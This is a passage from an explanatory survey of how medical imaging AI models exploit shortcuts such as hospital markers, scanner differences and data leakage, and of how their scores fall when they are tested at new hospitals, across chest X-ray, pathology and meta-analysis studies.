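This shortcut works only if the network can identify where an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do only that, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai.

One clue to which hospital took an X-ray was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner to show left or right, because its style varies between hospitals. Covering the marker would not have removed every clue. When the team divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the NIH as the source with at least 95% certainty. The researchers suspect this is due to subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images.

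Shortcuts of this kind also exist within a single hospital. Another network identified whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from inpatient wards or the emergency department, without a mistake on 6,254 test images. It could do this because the wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones, whose images the archive stored with the colours inverted, so that air looked white. The researchers noticed this only later, when they looked through the images by hand.

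Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could score slightly higher by recognising the machine. A random split puts patients from both departments in the training and test sets, so this gain would look like skill in the internal score. Zech and colleagues didn't test whether their pneumonia models used this clue. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (Janizek, Erion, DeGrave and colleagues, 2020) describes more direct evidence from hip X-rays. A hip-fracture model was using patients' age and sex, the scanner model and the hospital department. When the researchers studying it rebalanced the test set to control for these variables, it did no better than chance.

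Some shortcuts would still work at another hospital. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and many of the NIH X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show the tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a model could learn to find the tube, which is much easier to see than the collapse. It might then miss collapsed lungs in emergency patients who haven't been treated yet and so have no tube. Hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, so the model could score well on archived images from other hospitals and still be of little use to a doctor.

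Researchers can check whether a model uses tubes as a shortcut by scoring patients with and without tubes separately. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) makes this comparison for MedCLIP, a model pretrained on medical images and text. MedCLIP's predictions of collapsed lung on the NIH images were overconfident, but slightly better calibrated for patients with a tube.

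### Limits of the pneumonia experiment

In two of the five internal-external comparisons, the drop was not statistically significant. Both were at Indiana, where the score fell from 0.750 to 0.725 for the NIH model and from 0.802 to 0.756 for the Mount Sinai model. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, and the confidence intervals were about 0.16 wide, too wide to distinguish drops of this size from no drop. These two results are therefore weak evidence that the models performed as well at Indiana as on internal data.

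The hospitals also defined pneumonia differently. Curators labelled the Indiana images by hand from the radiologists' reports, and the NIH used software. Mount Sinai's images had no labels, so the team trained a program to read the reports, and it counted pneumonia as present whenever the radiologist raised it as a possibility. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, an earlier version of the paper, describes a check of the program on 122 reports that people had also labelled. The program found 34 of the 41 pneumonia cases and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 81. Disagreement over what counts as pneumonia may therefore explain some of the drop between Mount Sinai and the NIH, and some of the large difference in prevalence.

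### COVID-19

The same problem was much more extreme in the networks that research groups rushed to build in 2020 to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Many groups reported very high held-out scores. But many of these groups had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

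DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) investigated the consequences in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2021. They trained DenseNet-121 networks in the way the published papers described, using two collections:

- The mixed-source collection copied common practice. Its 408 COVID-19 images came from an online repository of figures from scientific papers and other websites, and its 112,120 negative images came from the NIH.
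- The Valencia collection was closer to ideal. Its 1,596 COVID-19 images and 96,270 negative images all came from one region of Spain, and the same research team had published both sets. The negative images were from a single hospital, however, and from a different period.

DeGrave and colleagues report that the network trained on the mixed-source collection had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from that collection and 0.76 on the Valencia images. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the network lost about half of its advantage over guessing. The network trained on the Valencia collection fell from 0.995 on held-out Valencia images to 0.70 on the mixed-source images, so drawing all the training images from one region did not help.

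The team tested two other explanations for the gap. Large networks might be more prone to shortcuts, so the team tried two simpler models, but the gap remained. The mixed-source images might also have shown more obvious disease, since many came from journal figures. The team relabelled the Valencia images, counting a case as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the gap still remained.

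They then looked for the shortcuts. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a prediction, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart. The team also used a generative network to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and the reverse. The network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but it also frequently added and removed markers.

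Maps like these are only suggestive, so the team edited the images. Putting the marker from a positive X-ray on a negative one raised the network's estimated chance of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%, a bigger change than almost any of 1,000 random patches of the same size produced. In another experiment, they moved the shoulders in a negative image up to its top corners, because patients in the positive images tended to be positioned that way. This multiplied the odds of COVID-19 by more than 600, but the prediction was still under 1%, so position alone wasn't enough to change the diagnosis.

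DeGrave and colleagues also found that an external test can miss shortcuts. They trained networks to identify the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, which had AUCs of at least 0.949 on the other collection. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a model can use sex as a clue in both, and its external score will be too high as well. The researchers infer that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, but they didn't measure how much of the 0.76 came from shortcuts of this kind.

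Janizek, one of the researchers, told the magazine *Physics World* that changing the network's architecture had a limited effect, while collecting better data had a sizeable one. The researchers recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases.

Later work supports this emphasis on data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest x-ray data sets* describes networks that each detect one type of shortcut, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the positive cases from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The researchers found both shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset that computer scientists assembled, and neither in three datasets that medical professionals curated. Those three datasets may still contain shortcuts that nobody has built a detector for.

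A COVID-19 model can also perform about as well at new hospitals as on data from its original source. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.82 on later patients from the original source and 0.81, 0.82 and 0.79 on three outside datasets, although the patients and makes of scanner differed. The internal score of 0.82 was a far better guide to performance elsewhere than the much higher score of 0.992. The researchers used the same threshold everywhere, and sensitivity stayed between 45% and 52%, so the model missed about half of the patients with COVID-19.

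### Removing a known shortcut

Janizek and colleagues tried to train a pneumonia model that couldn't use one shortcut, the direction of the X-ray beam. In a standard chest X-ray, the beam passes from the patient's back to the front. Portable machines send it from front to back, and because hospitals use them for sicker patients, front-to-back images normally show more disease. In the Stanford CheXpert data the pattern was reversed, with pneumonia in 2.1% of front-to-back images and 3.9% of back-to-front ones. A model that learned this shortcut from the Stanford data would make mistakes at a hospital with the usual pattern.

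The researchers trained two networks against each other. One estimated the chance of pneumonia from the X-ray. The other received only that estimate and predicted the direction of the beam. The researchers adjusted the pneumonia network to predict the disease well while making the second network less accurate, and continued until the second network could do no better than chance.

The researchers trained a model on the Stanford images and tested it on MIMIC-CXR, a large collection from a Boston hospital. The same software had labelled both collections, so this test avoids one of the main doubts about the Zech experiment, which is that its collections were labelled in different ways.

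| Training method | AUC at Stanford | AUC at Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.791 | 0.703 |
| Adversarial (two competing networks) | 0.747 | 0.739 |
| Beam direction as an extra input | 0.793 | 0.715 |
| Deleting images until prevalence matched | 0.684 | 0.689 |
| Reweighting the training images | 0.685 | 0.648 |

The adversarial model scored lower than the standard model at Stanford but had the highest score at Boston. A developer choosing by held-out Stanford scores would have rejected the adversarial model.

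This method only removes shortcuts that somebody has thought of and recorded. Deleting images until both beam directions have the same prevalence is simpler, but it removed 77,117 images, or 35% of the researchers' training data. Another idea is to keep only the lungs in each image. This is unlikely to be enough, because Janizek and colleagues found that pixels within the lungs also reveal the beam direction. Bassi and Attux tried it in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19 in Chest X-ray Images* and still found signs of dataset bias.

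### Carrying a threshold to another collection

The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a hospital has to choose one. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) tested how well thresholds transfer between four large public collections: CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR, the NIH's ChestX-ray14, and PadChest from Spain. They trained seven types of network on each collection to recognise six categories, such as pneumonia, an enlarged heart and no finding. For each category, they picked the threshold that worked best on tuning data from the same collection, then applied it unchanged to the other three.

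Specificity, averaged over the six categories, was between 0.55 and 0.88 on held-out images from the training collection. On the other collections it rarely rose above 0.4 and was often close to zero. One network trained on the NIH collection had a sensitivity of 0.999 and a specificity of 0.001 on the Boston images, so it labelled almost every image positive for almost every category.

A model's threshold can fail on new data even when the model still ranks patients well. One network trained on the Stanford images had an AUC of 0.816 there and 0.880 on the Spanish images, so it ranked the Spanish patients better than Stanford's own. But at the Stanford threshold, its specificity in Spain was 0.10. An external test that reported only the AUC would not have shown this failure.

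The AUCs in this study also fell much further than in others. Most of the networks trained on the Boston images scored about 0.5 on the Stanford ones, which is no better than guessing. Moving between these two hospitals probably doesn't usually lower the AUC this much, because Janizek and colleagues saw a drop of only 0.088 in the opposite direction. Rafferty and Rajan cut their Stanford data to 14,180 images and ran each experiment with a single random seed, whereas Janizek and colleagues started with more than 190,000 images. Results also varied a lot between networks. Another network scored 0.543 on the same move from Stanford to Spain. The size of these AUC drops is therefore uncertain, though the failure of the thresholds fits the other evidence.

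### Progress since 2018

Researchers now have better tools for finding shortcuts before they train a model. These include shortcut detectors and the free software described in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, which checks large collections of X-rays and suggests which images a person should review.

Performance at new hospitals has not clearly improved. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on the Stanford images and tested them on the Boston ones. The AUC fell by 0.073 to 0.125, compared with 0.055 and 0.085 between Mount Sinai and the NIH in 2018. The 2026 study tested for fluid around the lungs and collapsed lung rather than pneumonia, and its internal test set had only 202 images, which the team had also used to choose the models. The internal scores may therefore be somewhat too high, and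 the true drop smaller.

Adjusting a model's confidence on data from its original hospital doesn't solve the problem either. Zhang, Lam and colleagues rescaled the predictions using the Stanford images, but calibration at Boston barely changed. The models also became more confident in their wrong answers in all four combinations of network and condition.

Thresholds can be unreliable even within one benchmark. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) covers a set of children's X-rays with official tuning and test sets. On the test set, the average of sensitivity and specificity was 0.083 lower with thresholds chosen on the tuning set than with the best possible threshold. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because finding the best threshold requires the test labels.

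Most of these experiments used DenseNet-121, so they don't show how newer and larger models would do. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) tests two such models on a different task, detecting computer-generated X-rays. The researchers set the threshold on NIH images to give 5% false alarms, then ran the detectors on 957 real X-rays from Indiana. The detector built on DINOv3, a general image model, wrongly flagged 59.4% of them. The one built on MedGemma, a medical model, flagged 15.9%, still about three times the intended rate. Every Indiana image was real, so neither prevalence nor disagreement between radiologists can explain the false alarms.

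## Experiments with tissue slides from several laboratories and scanners

X-ray archives from two hospitals differ in patients, machines and labels all at once, which makes it hard to separate the effects of these differences on a model's score. Pathologists can isolate the effect of scanning because the same glass slide can be scanned repeatedly. If a laboratory scans one slide on six machines, any difference between a model's six outputs must come from the scanning.

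### How a laboratory marks its slides

Before a slide reaches a scanner, technicians either freeze the tissue or soak it in formalin and embed it in paraffin wax. Each method leaves its own flaws in the tissue. They then cut a thin section, mount it on glass and stain it with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. The shade depends on the recipe and the time in each dye. *The accuracy–utility gap* adds that fixation time and section thickness also change how the tissue looks. The scanner's light source, lens, software and file compression all affect the digital image. A difference between groups of samples that comes from preparation or scanning rather than biology is called a batch effect.

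Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, measured how easily a network can recognise these marks. They used The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive of more than 20,000 digital slides with genetic and clinical data, to which many hospitals sent tissue. For each of six cancers, they trained a network to identify the hospital a slide came from. The average AUC ranged from 0.964 for squamous lung cancer to 0.998 for clear cell kidney cancer. A network given only the patients' clinical characteristics averaged 0.623, so differences between the hospitals' patients explain little of the networks' performance.

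Pathology researchers have two standard ways to deal with colour differences between slides. Stain normalisation recolours every slide to match a common standard, and colour augmentation changes the colours at random during training so that the model can't rely on them. Howard and colleagues found that models could still identify which hospital a slide came from after normalisation, with an average AUC above 0.85 for every cancer, whichever method they used. Converting the slides to greyscale lowered the AUC the most. Normalisation reduced some colour differences but barely affected texture, which is how the brightness of neighbouring pixels is related. Researchers can't simply remove texture, because it also carries information about the tumour.

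In another experiment, the team used slides from a single hospital, the University of Pittsburgh, so the data should have few batch effects. They raised the hue, saturation and brightness of 23 patients' slides by up to 5% and trained a network to pick those patients out of a group of 69. It did so perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00, and the AUC was still at least 0.934 after stain normalisation.

### Keeping each hospital on one side of the split

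As with the pneumonia cohorts, recognising the hospital helps a model only if the outcome differs between hospitals. Most outcomes in TCGA do differ. Cancer stage varied significantly between hospitals in all six cancers. In breast cancer, every other characteristic the team tested also varied significantly, including age, ancestry and hormone receptor status.

Ordinary cross-validation spreads each hospital's patients across all the folds, so the model trains on slides from the same hospitals it will be tested on. Howard and colleagues compared this method with preserved-site cross-validation, which puts all of a hospital's patients in one fold. It resembles leave-one-site-out validation, except that each fold contains several hospitals.

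Assigning hospitals to folds at random can put most of the patients with a rare mutation in the same fold. The team therefore chose the assignment that minimises

Error = Σ (N_fc − N_f / k)²

Here k is the number of folds, N_f is the total number of patients with outcome f, and N_fc is the number of those patients in fold c. The sum runs over every outcome and fold. The unknowns are yes-or-no choices about whether each hospital goes in each fold, and the error is a sum of squares, so this is a quadratic programming problem that standard software can solve.

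For example, suppose six hospitals contribute 300 patients, 90 of whom have a mutation:

| Hospital | With mutation | Without mutation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 |
| B | 0 | 30 |
| C | 20 | 50 |
| D | 10 | 20 |
| E | 25 | 60 |
| F | 5 | 10 |

Each of the three folds should have 30 patients with the mutation and 70 without. Pairing A with B, C with D, and E with F achieves this exactly, so the error is 0. Pairing A with D and B with C instead would put 40 patients with the mutation in one fold and 20 in another, for an error of 4 × 10² = 400.

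Howard and colleagues found a perfectly balanced assignment for 32 of the 58 features they studied. For seven others, at least one fold was off by more than ten patients. All seven were in colorectal cancer, where fewer hospitals had contributed.

### When the ordinary score misleads

The team trained models to predict each of the 58 features with both kinds of cross-validation. The AUC was 0.069 lower on average with preserved sites, but the change ranged from a rise of 0.042 to a fall of 0.291. Ordinary cross-validation suggested that 56 of the features were predictable. With preserved sites, the AUC declined for 51 of these, and for 20 it was no longer distinguishable from that of guessing.

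| Feature | Cancer | Ordinary AUC | Preserved-site AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry | Squamous lung | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| RHOA mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| ALK gene fusion | Squamous lung | 0.678 | 0.404 |
| Three years without progression | Squamous lung | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mucinous (mucus-producing) type | Colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

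Among the other features, performance did not change for tumour grade in head and neck cancer or for HER2 status in breast cancer (HER2 is a protein that some treatments target). It barely changed for oestrogen receptor status or for distinguishing the two main types of breast cancer.

HER2 and oestrogen receptor status also varied between hospitals, so an uneven spread of cases isn't enough to make the ordinary score misleading. It also matters how clearly the outcome shows in the tissue. Pathologists grade a tumour by its appearance under the microscope, so a model that predicts grade has plenty of real evidence to use. Ancestry leaves a much fainter trace in the tissue, if any, and varies greatly between hospitals because they serve different areas. An ordinary held-out score is therefore most misleading when the outcome varies between hospitals and is hard to see in the tissue.

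The University of Chicago was the only hospital whose breast cancer patients in the archive mostly had African ancestry. Models from ordinary cross-validation wrongly predicted African ancestry for patients there significantly more often than models from preserved-site cross-validation. Only 3 of the 20 patients had European ancestry, so this result is more of an illustration than a reliable estimate.

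External tests support the results in colorectal cancer. Models that detect BRAF mutations or microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair, had already kept their accuracy on patients from outside the archive, and both features remained detectable with preserved sites.

A preserved-site score can be too low, however. If a real link between tissue and outcome exists in only one hospital's patients, the method discards it. Some mutations were also rare, so chance may explain part of the decline in their scores. An AUC of 0.404 is worse than guessing, which could be due to chance when there are few positive cases, or to a shortcut that predicts the opposite at the next hospital.

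### Foundation models and the hospital signature

Howard and colleagues used a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. Most pathology research now uses foundation models, which are large models pretrained on unlabelled data and then adapted to many tasks. Pathology foundation models are sometimes pretrained on more than a million slides. They turn each small tile of a slide into a list of numbers called an embedding, and tiles the model treats as similar get embeddings that are close together. Researchers then train a much smaller classifier on the embeddings.

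Even a model pretrained on slides from many laboratories might not learn to ignore staining, because pretraining rewards it for capturing whatever patterns recur in the slides. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) point out in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that these patterns include the marks of staining and scanning.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten foundation models on 2,000 tiles from five cancer types and five medical centres. For each tile, they found the 50 tiles with the closest embeddings. Their robustness index is the number of these neighbours with the same cancer type divided by the number from the same centre. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. Another, Phikon-v2, scored 0.74, and a simple classifier could name the centre from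 its embeddings with 99.3% accuracy.

The researchers' classifier gave each tile the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours. When it was wrong, they also checked which centre the misleading neighbours came from. With five centres, about 20% would come from the tile's own centre by chance. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the tile's own centre.

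A neighbour that shares both the cancer type and the centre adds to both counts, so it doesn't help show which matters more. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PathoROB, a benchmark with a revised index that leaves these neighbours out and runs from 0 to 1. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later prostate cancer benchmark, the 20 models tested in the PathoROB study scored between 0.463 and 0.877. Models with more pretraining data tended to score higher. Even combining stain normalisation with a correction of the embeddings did not stop accuracy from dropping between centres.

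Grisi and colleagues found a flaw in the revised index as well. If none of a tile's nearest neighbours is informative, the tile drops out of the calculation. On a set of 20,400 lymph node tiles called Camelyon, only 10% to 46% of tiles counted, depending on the model, so the index compared models on different data. Their alternative scores every tile. For a tumour tile from hospital A, it works as follows:

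1. Leave out all tiles from the same slide.
2. Find the five closest tumour tiles from other hospitals and average their distances. Call this d_biology.
3. Find the five closest normal tiles from hospital A and average their distances. Call this d_centre.
4. Calculate the margin:

margin = (d_centre − d_biology) / (d_centre + d_biology)

If d_biology is 0.20 and d_centre is 0.30, the margin is (0.30 − 0.20) / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.2. A positive margin means the model represents a tumour as more similar to tumours from other hospitals than to normal tissue from the same hospital. A negative margin means the hospital affects the representation more than the disease does.

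Grisi and colleagues calculated margins for 20 pathology models. From the Camelyon embeddings, a simple classifier recovered the medical centre with a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across centres) of 0.91 to 1.00. It told tumour from normal tissue with a balanced accuracy of 0.93 to 0.99. The median margin was negative for seven of the 20 models. These are four of the models:

| Model | Accuracy for tumour | Accuracy for centre | Median margin | Tiles with a margin of zero or less |
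|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.988 | 0.957 | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 0.971 | 0.954 | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| UNI | 0.982 | 0.999 | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Hibou-L | 0.971 | 1.000 | −0.44 | 99.3% |

CONCH and Hibou-L recognise tumours equally well, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them. But in Hibou-L's embeddings, a typical tile is about 2.6 times as far from the closest matching tissue from other hospitals as it is from the closest non-matching tissue from its own hospital.

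Specialised pretraining did not reliably help. A general image model, DINOv2, had a higher median margin than 11 of the 20 pathology models. *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (2026) similarly reports that general AI models that handle both text and images were better than the specialised models at matching similar tissue across institutions, despite having no special training in pathology.

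The margins depend on the data. On tiles from TCGA, only one of the 20 models had a negative median, and on a set of oesophageal cancer tiles none did. The method also works only for recorded differences, such as the name of the centre.

### From embeddings to diagnoses

An embedding can contain the hospital's signature without the final classifier using it. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested whether classifiers do use it, with a design much like the artificial pneumonia cohorts in the previous section. Using slides from two hospitals at a time, they kept the number of training slides fixed, varied the link between hospital and diagnosis in those slides from none to the strongest possible, and always tested on slides with no such link. Across six foundation models and four datasets, accuracy fell as the link grew stronger, in most cases substantially.

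The team also tried ComBat, a method from genetics that shifts and rescales each hospital's numbers to remove differences between hospitals. It made the overall results worse in 34 of 48 combinations of model, dataset and classifier, possibly because it also removes information about the disease. If nearly all the malignant slides come from one hospital, removing the differences between hospitals will almost certainly remove some of the difference between diagnoses too.

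Grisi and colleagues ran a similar test on tiles and found that models with higher margins lost less accuracy as the link grew stronger. The rank correlation was 0.88 to 0.93 at hospitals that had supplied training data and 0.64 to 0.85 at new ones. A model's margin is therefore useful for spotting this problem before anyone trains a classifier, but it predicts performance less well at a new hospital.

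### The same tissue on different scanners

*Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) used 200 breast tumours and four scanners to study models that find dividing cells. The models' average F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV into one number from 0 to 1, was 0.683 when they were trained on images from the same scanner as the test images, and 0.325 when they were trained on images from one other scanner. Aubreville also estimated the distance between the scanners' images without using labels, as in the domain-adaptation bound, but the estimate did not reflect the drop in performance.

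In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025), Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six commercial scanners. They trained classifiers on the embeddings of five foundation models to predict whether a tumour had a mutation in the EGFR gene, which affects the choice of drug. The training slides came from two public archives. On 224 test specimens, the AUC was between 0.733 and 0.821.

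For each specimen, the researchers compared the classifier's six outputs. The standard deviation was 32% to 45% of the average, depending on the foundation model. This ratio may exaggerate the problem, because the outputs were raw scores that can be positive or negative, and the ratio becomes very large when their average is close to zero. But the classifier should have given the same answer each time, because the patient and the tissue were the same.

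*Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 foundation models on 384 breast cancer slides scanned on five devices. The AUC stayed largely stable but calibration varied between scanners, as can happen when a new scanner raises or lowers every patient's score. Larger models were not reliably more robust.

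### Choosing a model by its held-out score

Developers often use held-out scores to choose between models as well as to estimate how well one will do. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, tested whether this works for 15 image models that classify white blood cells into five types. They trained a simple classifier on each model's embeddings of images from one public dataset, then tested it on held-out images from that dataset and on three other datasets from different laboratories and microscopes.

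On the held-out images, every model had an average F1 score between 0.98 and 0.997. On the other datasets, scores fell by 34% to 72%, and the order of the models changed. The best model on the held-out images, DinoBloom-L, ranked tenth of 15 on the dataset with the largest shift, scoring 0.552 against 0.704 for the top model. The researchers then used each of the four datasets in turn for training. In 8 of the 12 pairings of a training dataset with a new dataset, the model that was best on held-out data was not the best on the new dataset.

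The models were also poorly calibrated on the new dataset. The average gap between their confidence and their actual accuracy was 0.35, up from 0.004 on the original dataset. Recalibrating on the original dataset reduced the gap only to 0.32, much as recalibrating on Stanford images had not helped with Boston X-rays. Recalibrating with labels from the new dataset reduced it to 0.07.

The datasets didn't consistently identify patients, so the researchers split the images at random. Patient overlap may have inflated the held-out scores. The overlap can't explain the whole gap, but it may be one reason the 15 scores were so close together and so uninformative.

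### Leakage in slide benchmarks

Some newer models answer written questions about a slide, such as what type of cancer it shows. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, checked whether the slides used to test these models also appear in their training data. Each TCGA slide has a barcode that identifies the hospital, the patient and the slide, so they could compare barcodes directly between eight training collections and four benchmarks.

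The training collection WSI-Bench contained every patient in the test set of another benchmark, WSI-VQA. Of the patients in WSI-Bench's own test set, 83.1% were also in its training set. WSI-VQA's training and test sets had no patients in common, but every test patient came from a hospital that was also in the training set. This split would pass a check for patient overlap, but a model could still use the hospital's signature as a shortcut.

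To estimate the effect on scores, the researchers ran one published model, WSI-LLaVA, on a benchmark that mixed patients from its training data with new ones. The model scored higher on the patients it had trained on in all four subsets they reported, by 3.4 to 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap, on questions about microscopic detail, was 71.8% against 64.3%, but the score on new patients comes from only 14 cases. All four gaps are smaller than the standard error of the score on new patients, and at least two of the subsets overlap. The audit therefore gives strong evidence that leakage is widespread but weak evidence about how much it inflates scores. Developers usually don't disclose the data used to pretrain the underlying foundation models, so the researchers could not check it.

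### Training against scanner bias

Matched scans can also help to reduce the variation between scanners. Carloni and colleagues added a small network between the foundation model and the classifier. Using only 54 specimens, they trained it to bring together embeddings of the same specimen from different scanners and push apart embeddings of different specimens from the same scanner. The variation fell by 8% to 69%, and the AUC for EGFR mutations rose by 0.011 to 0.034. Training on three of the six types of scanner reduced the variation across all six by 27%.

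Other researchers have adjusted the foundation models themselves, so that every classifier later built on them benefits. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, raised the average PathoROB index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2's embeddings of the Camelyon tiles clustered by medical centre before fine-tuning and by whether the tissue contained cancer afterwards, even though none of those centres had supplied data for it. Performance on other pathology benchmarks mostly improved too. But the researchers, who work at the company Waiv, did not describe their training method, so nobody else can reproduce it.

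*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a similar method with public code. Its training data came from 46 types of human tissue, stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven machines. The method makes embeddings of the same spot under two different conditions more similar and embeddings of different spots less similar. The PathoROB index rose for all seven models in the study, by 0.048 to 0.366. The average AUC on 38 slide classification tasks from a separate archive rose by 0.009 to 0.038.

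The researchers used the PathoROB index to decide which version of each model to keep, so the gains on it are somewhat too high. Calibration also got worse for four of the seven models. On one set of classification tasks built from TCGA, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of five percentage points. The models may have lost useful information about the tissue, or they may have lost the ability to recognise hospitals, in which case the original scores were inflated and the lower ones are more accurate. Testing both versions of each model on slides from hospitals outside TCGA would help show which explanation is right.

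## Reviews that compare internal and external results

The experiments on X-rays and tissue slides showed how a model can lose accuracy at a new hospital, but the researchers chose datasets that would expose the problem. To find out how common this loss is, reviewers collect published studies that tested a model both on held-out data from its original source and on data from elsewhere and compare the two scores.

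### How often scores fall

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, found 83 such studies from January 2015 to April 2021, covering 86 algorithms. Of these, 70 (81%) did worse on the external data. AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* gives the full breakdown, which corresponds to these numbers:

| Change in AUC on external data | Algorithms | Share |
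|---|---|---|
| Rose by 0.10 or more | 1 | 1% |
| Rose by 0.05 to 0.10 | 3 | 3% |
| Changed by less than 0.05 | 40 | 47% |
| Fell by 0.05 to 0.10 | 21 | 24% |
| Fell by 0.10 or more | 21 | 24% |

The external datasets were usually smaller than the development datasets, so some of these changes are due to chance. But chance alone would raise about as many scores as it lowered, and the scores of 42 algorithms fell by at least 0.05 while only four rose by that much.

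Yu and colleagues also looked for study features associated with a larger or smaller drop, and found none. Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* quotes their finding that neither the size of the development dataset nor the number of institutions in it had a statistically significant effect on external performance. This seems to conflict with the pneumonia experiment, in which training on two hospitals gave a better result at Indiana than training on either one, but both findings can be true. Zech and colleagues kept the disease and the test patients the same, while the review compared algorithms for different diseases, body parts and types of scan. Those differences could easily hide a real benefit from more varied training data.

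*Radiology artificial intelligence*, a 2022 review by Kelly, Judge and colleagues known as RAISE, covered 535 radiology papers from 2015 to 2019. In the 77 that allowed a direct comparison, performance fell by an average of 6% at external validation, with changes ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. It fell by more than 10% in 17 of the 77 (22%). Yu and colleagues found a similar share of large drops, but the two reviews probably include some of the same papers, so they don't independently confirm each other. The 6% is not simply a drop in AUC, because over a third of the papers in the review mainly reported the Dice score, which measures how well an outline drawn by the model overlaps the correct one.

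Newer evidence suggests smaller drops, but there is very little of it. In *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025) found only six eligible CT and MRI studies from 2022 to mid-2025 that reported both internal and external results. The median fall in AUC was about 0.03 across the four models that had an AUC for both tests.

The reviewers emphasise that specificity fell by up to 24 percentage points. That figure comes from one study of neck fractures, with 50 patients who had a fracture and 50 who didn't, in which specificity fell from 94% to 70%. Specificity is measured on the 50 patients without a fracture, so the 95% confidence interval around 70% runs from about 56% to 81%. The model probably did get worse, but by an uncertain amount. Specificity fell by one point in another study and rose by two and four points in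 two others. These results give little support to the reviewers' view that specificity falls most in external testing.

### Reviews that find no average drop

Some meta-analyses average a task's internal and external scores separately. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* for models that predict from a scan whether treatment before surgery has eliminated a patient's tumour. The average AUC was 0.86 on 27 internal datasets and 0.84 on 16 external ones, a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.50).

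These averages are weak evidence that the models kept their accuracy. Only 10 of the 33 papers contributed to both the internal and external averages, so the comparison is mostly between different models. The external datasets had an average of 49 patients. One had only four patients whose tumour was gone, so the model's sensitivity could only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. If a paper described several models, the reviewers used the one with the highest AUC, which probably makes both averages too high. They also counted later patients from the same hospital as external. Of the 33 studies, 32 took place in China.

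The range of results is more informative than the average. A prediction interval estimates where the true performance would fall in a new study of the same kind, whereas a confidence interval around an average shows only how uncertain that average is. For sensitivity, the 95% prediction interval was 0.57 to 0.89 in internal testing and 0.34 to 0.93 in external testing. At a new hospital, such a model might therefore identify anywhere from a third to nearly all of the patients who had responded fully.

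A review's internal and external averages can come from entirely different studies. *Early warning of postoperative recurrence in trigeminal neuralgia* covers models that predict whether a type of facial nerve pain will return after surgery. The average AUC was 0.81 for internal results, from five studies, and 0.83 for external results, from two other studies. Since no study was in both groups, these averages can't show whether any model's score changed on external data.

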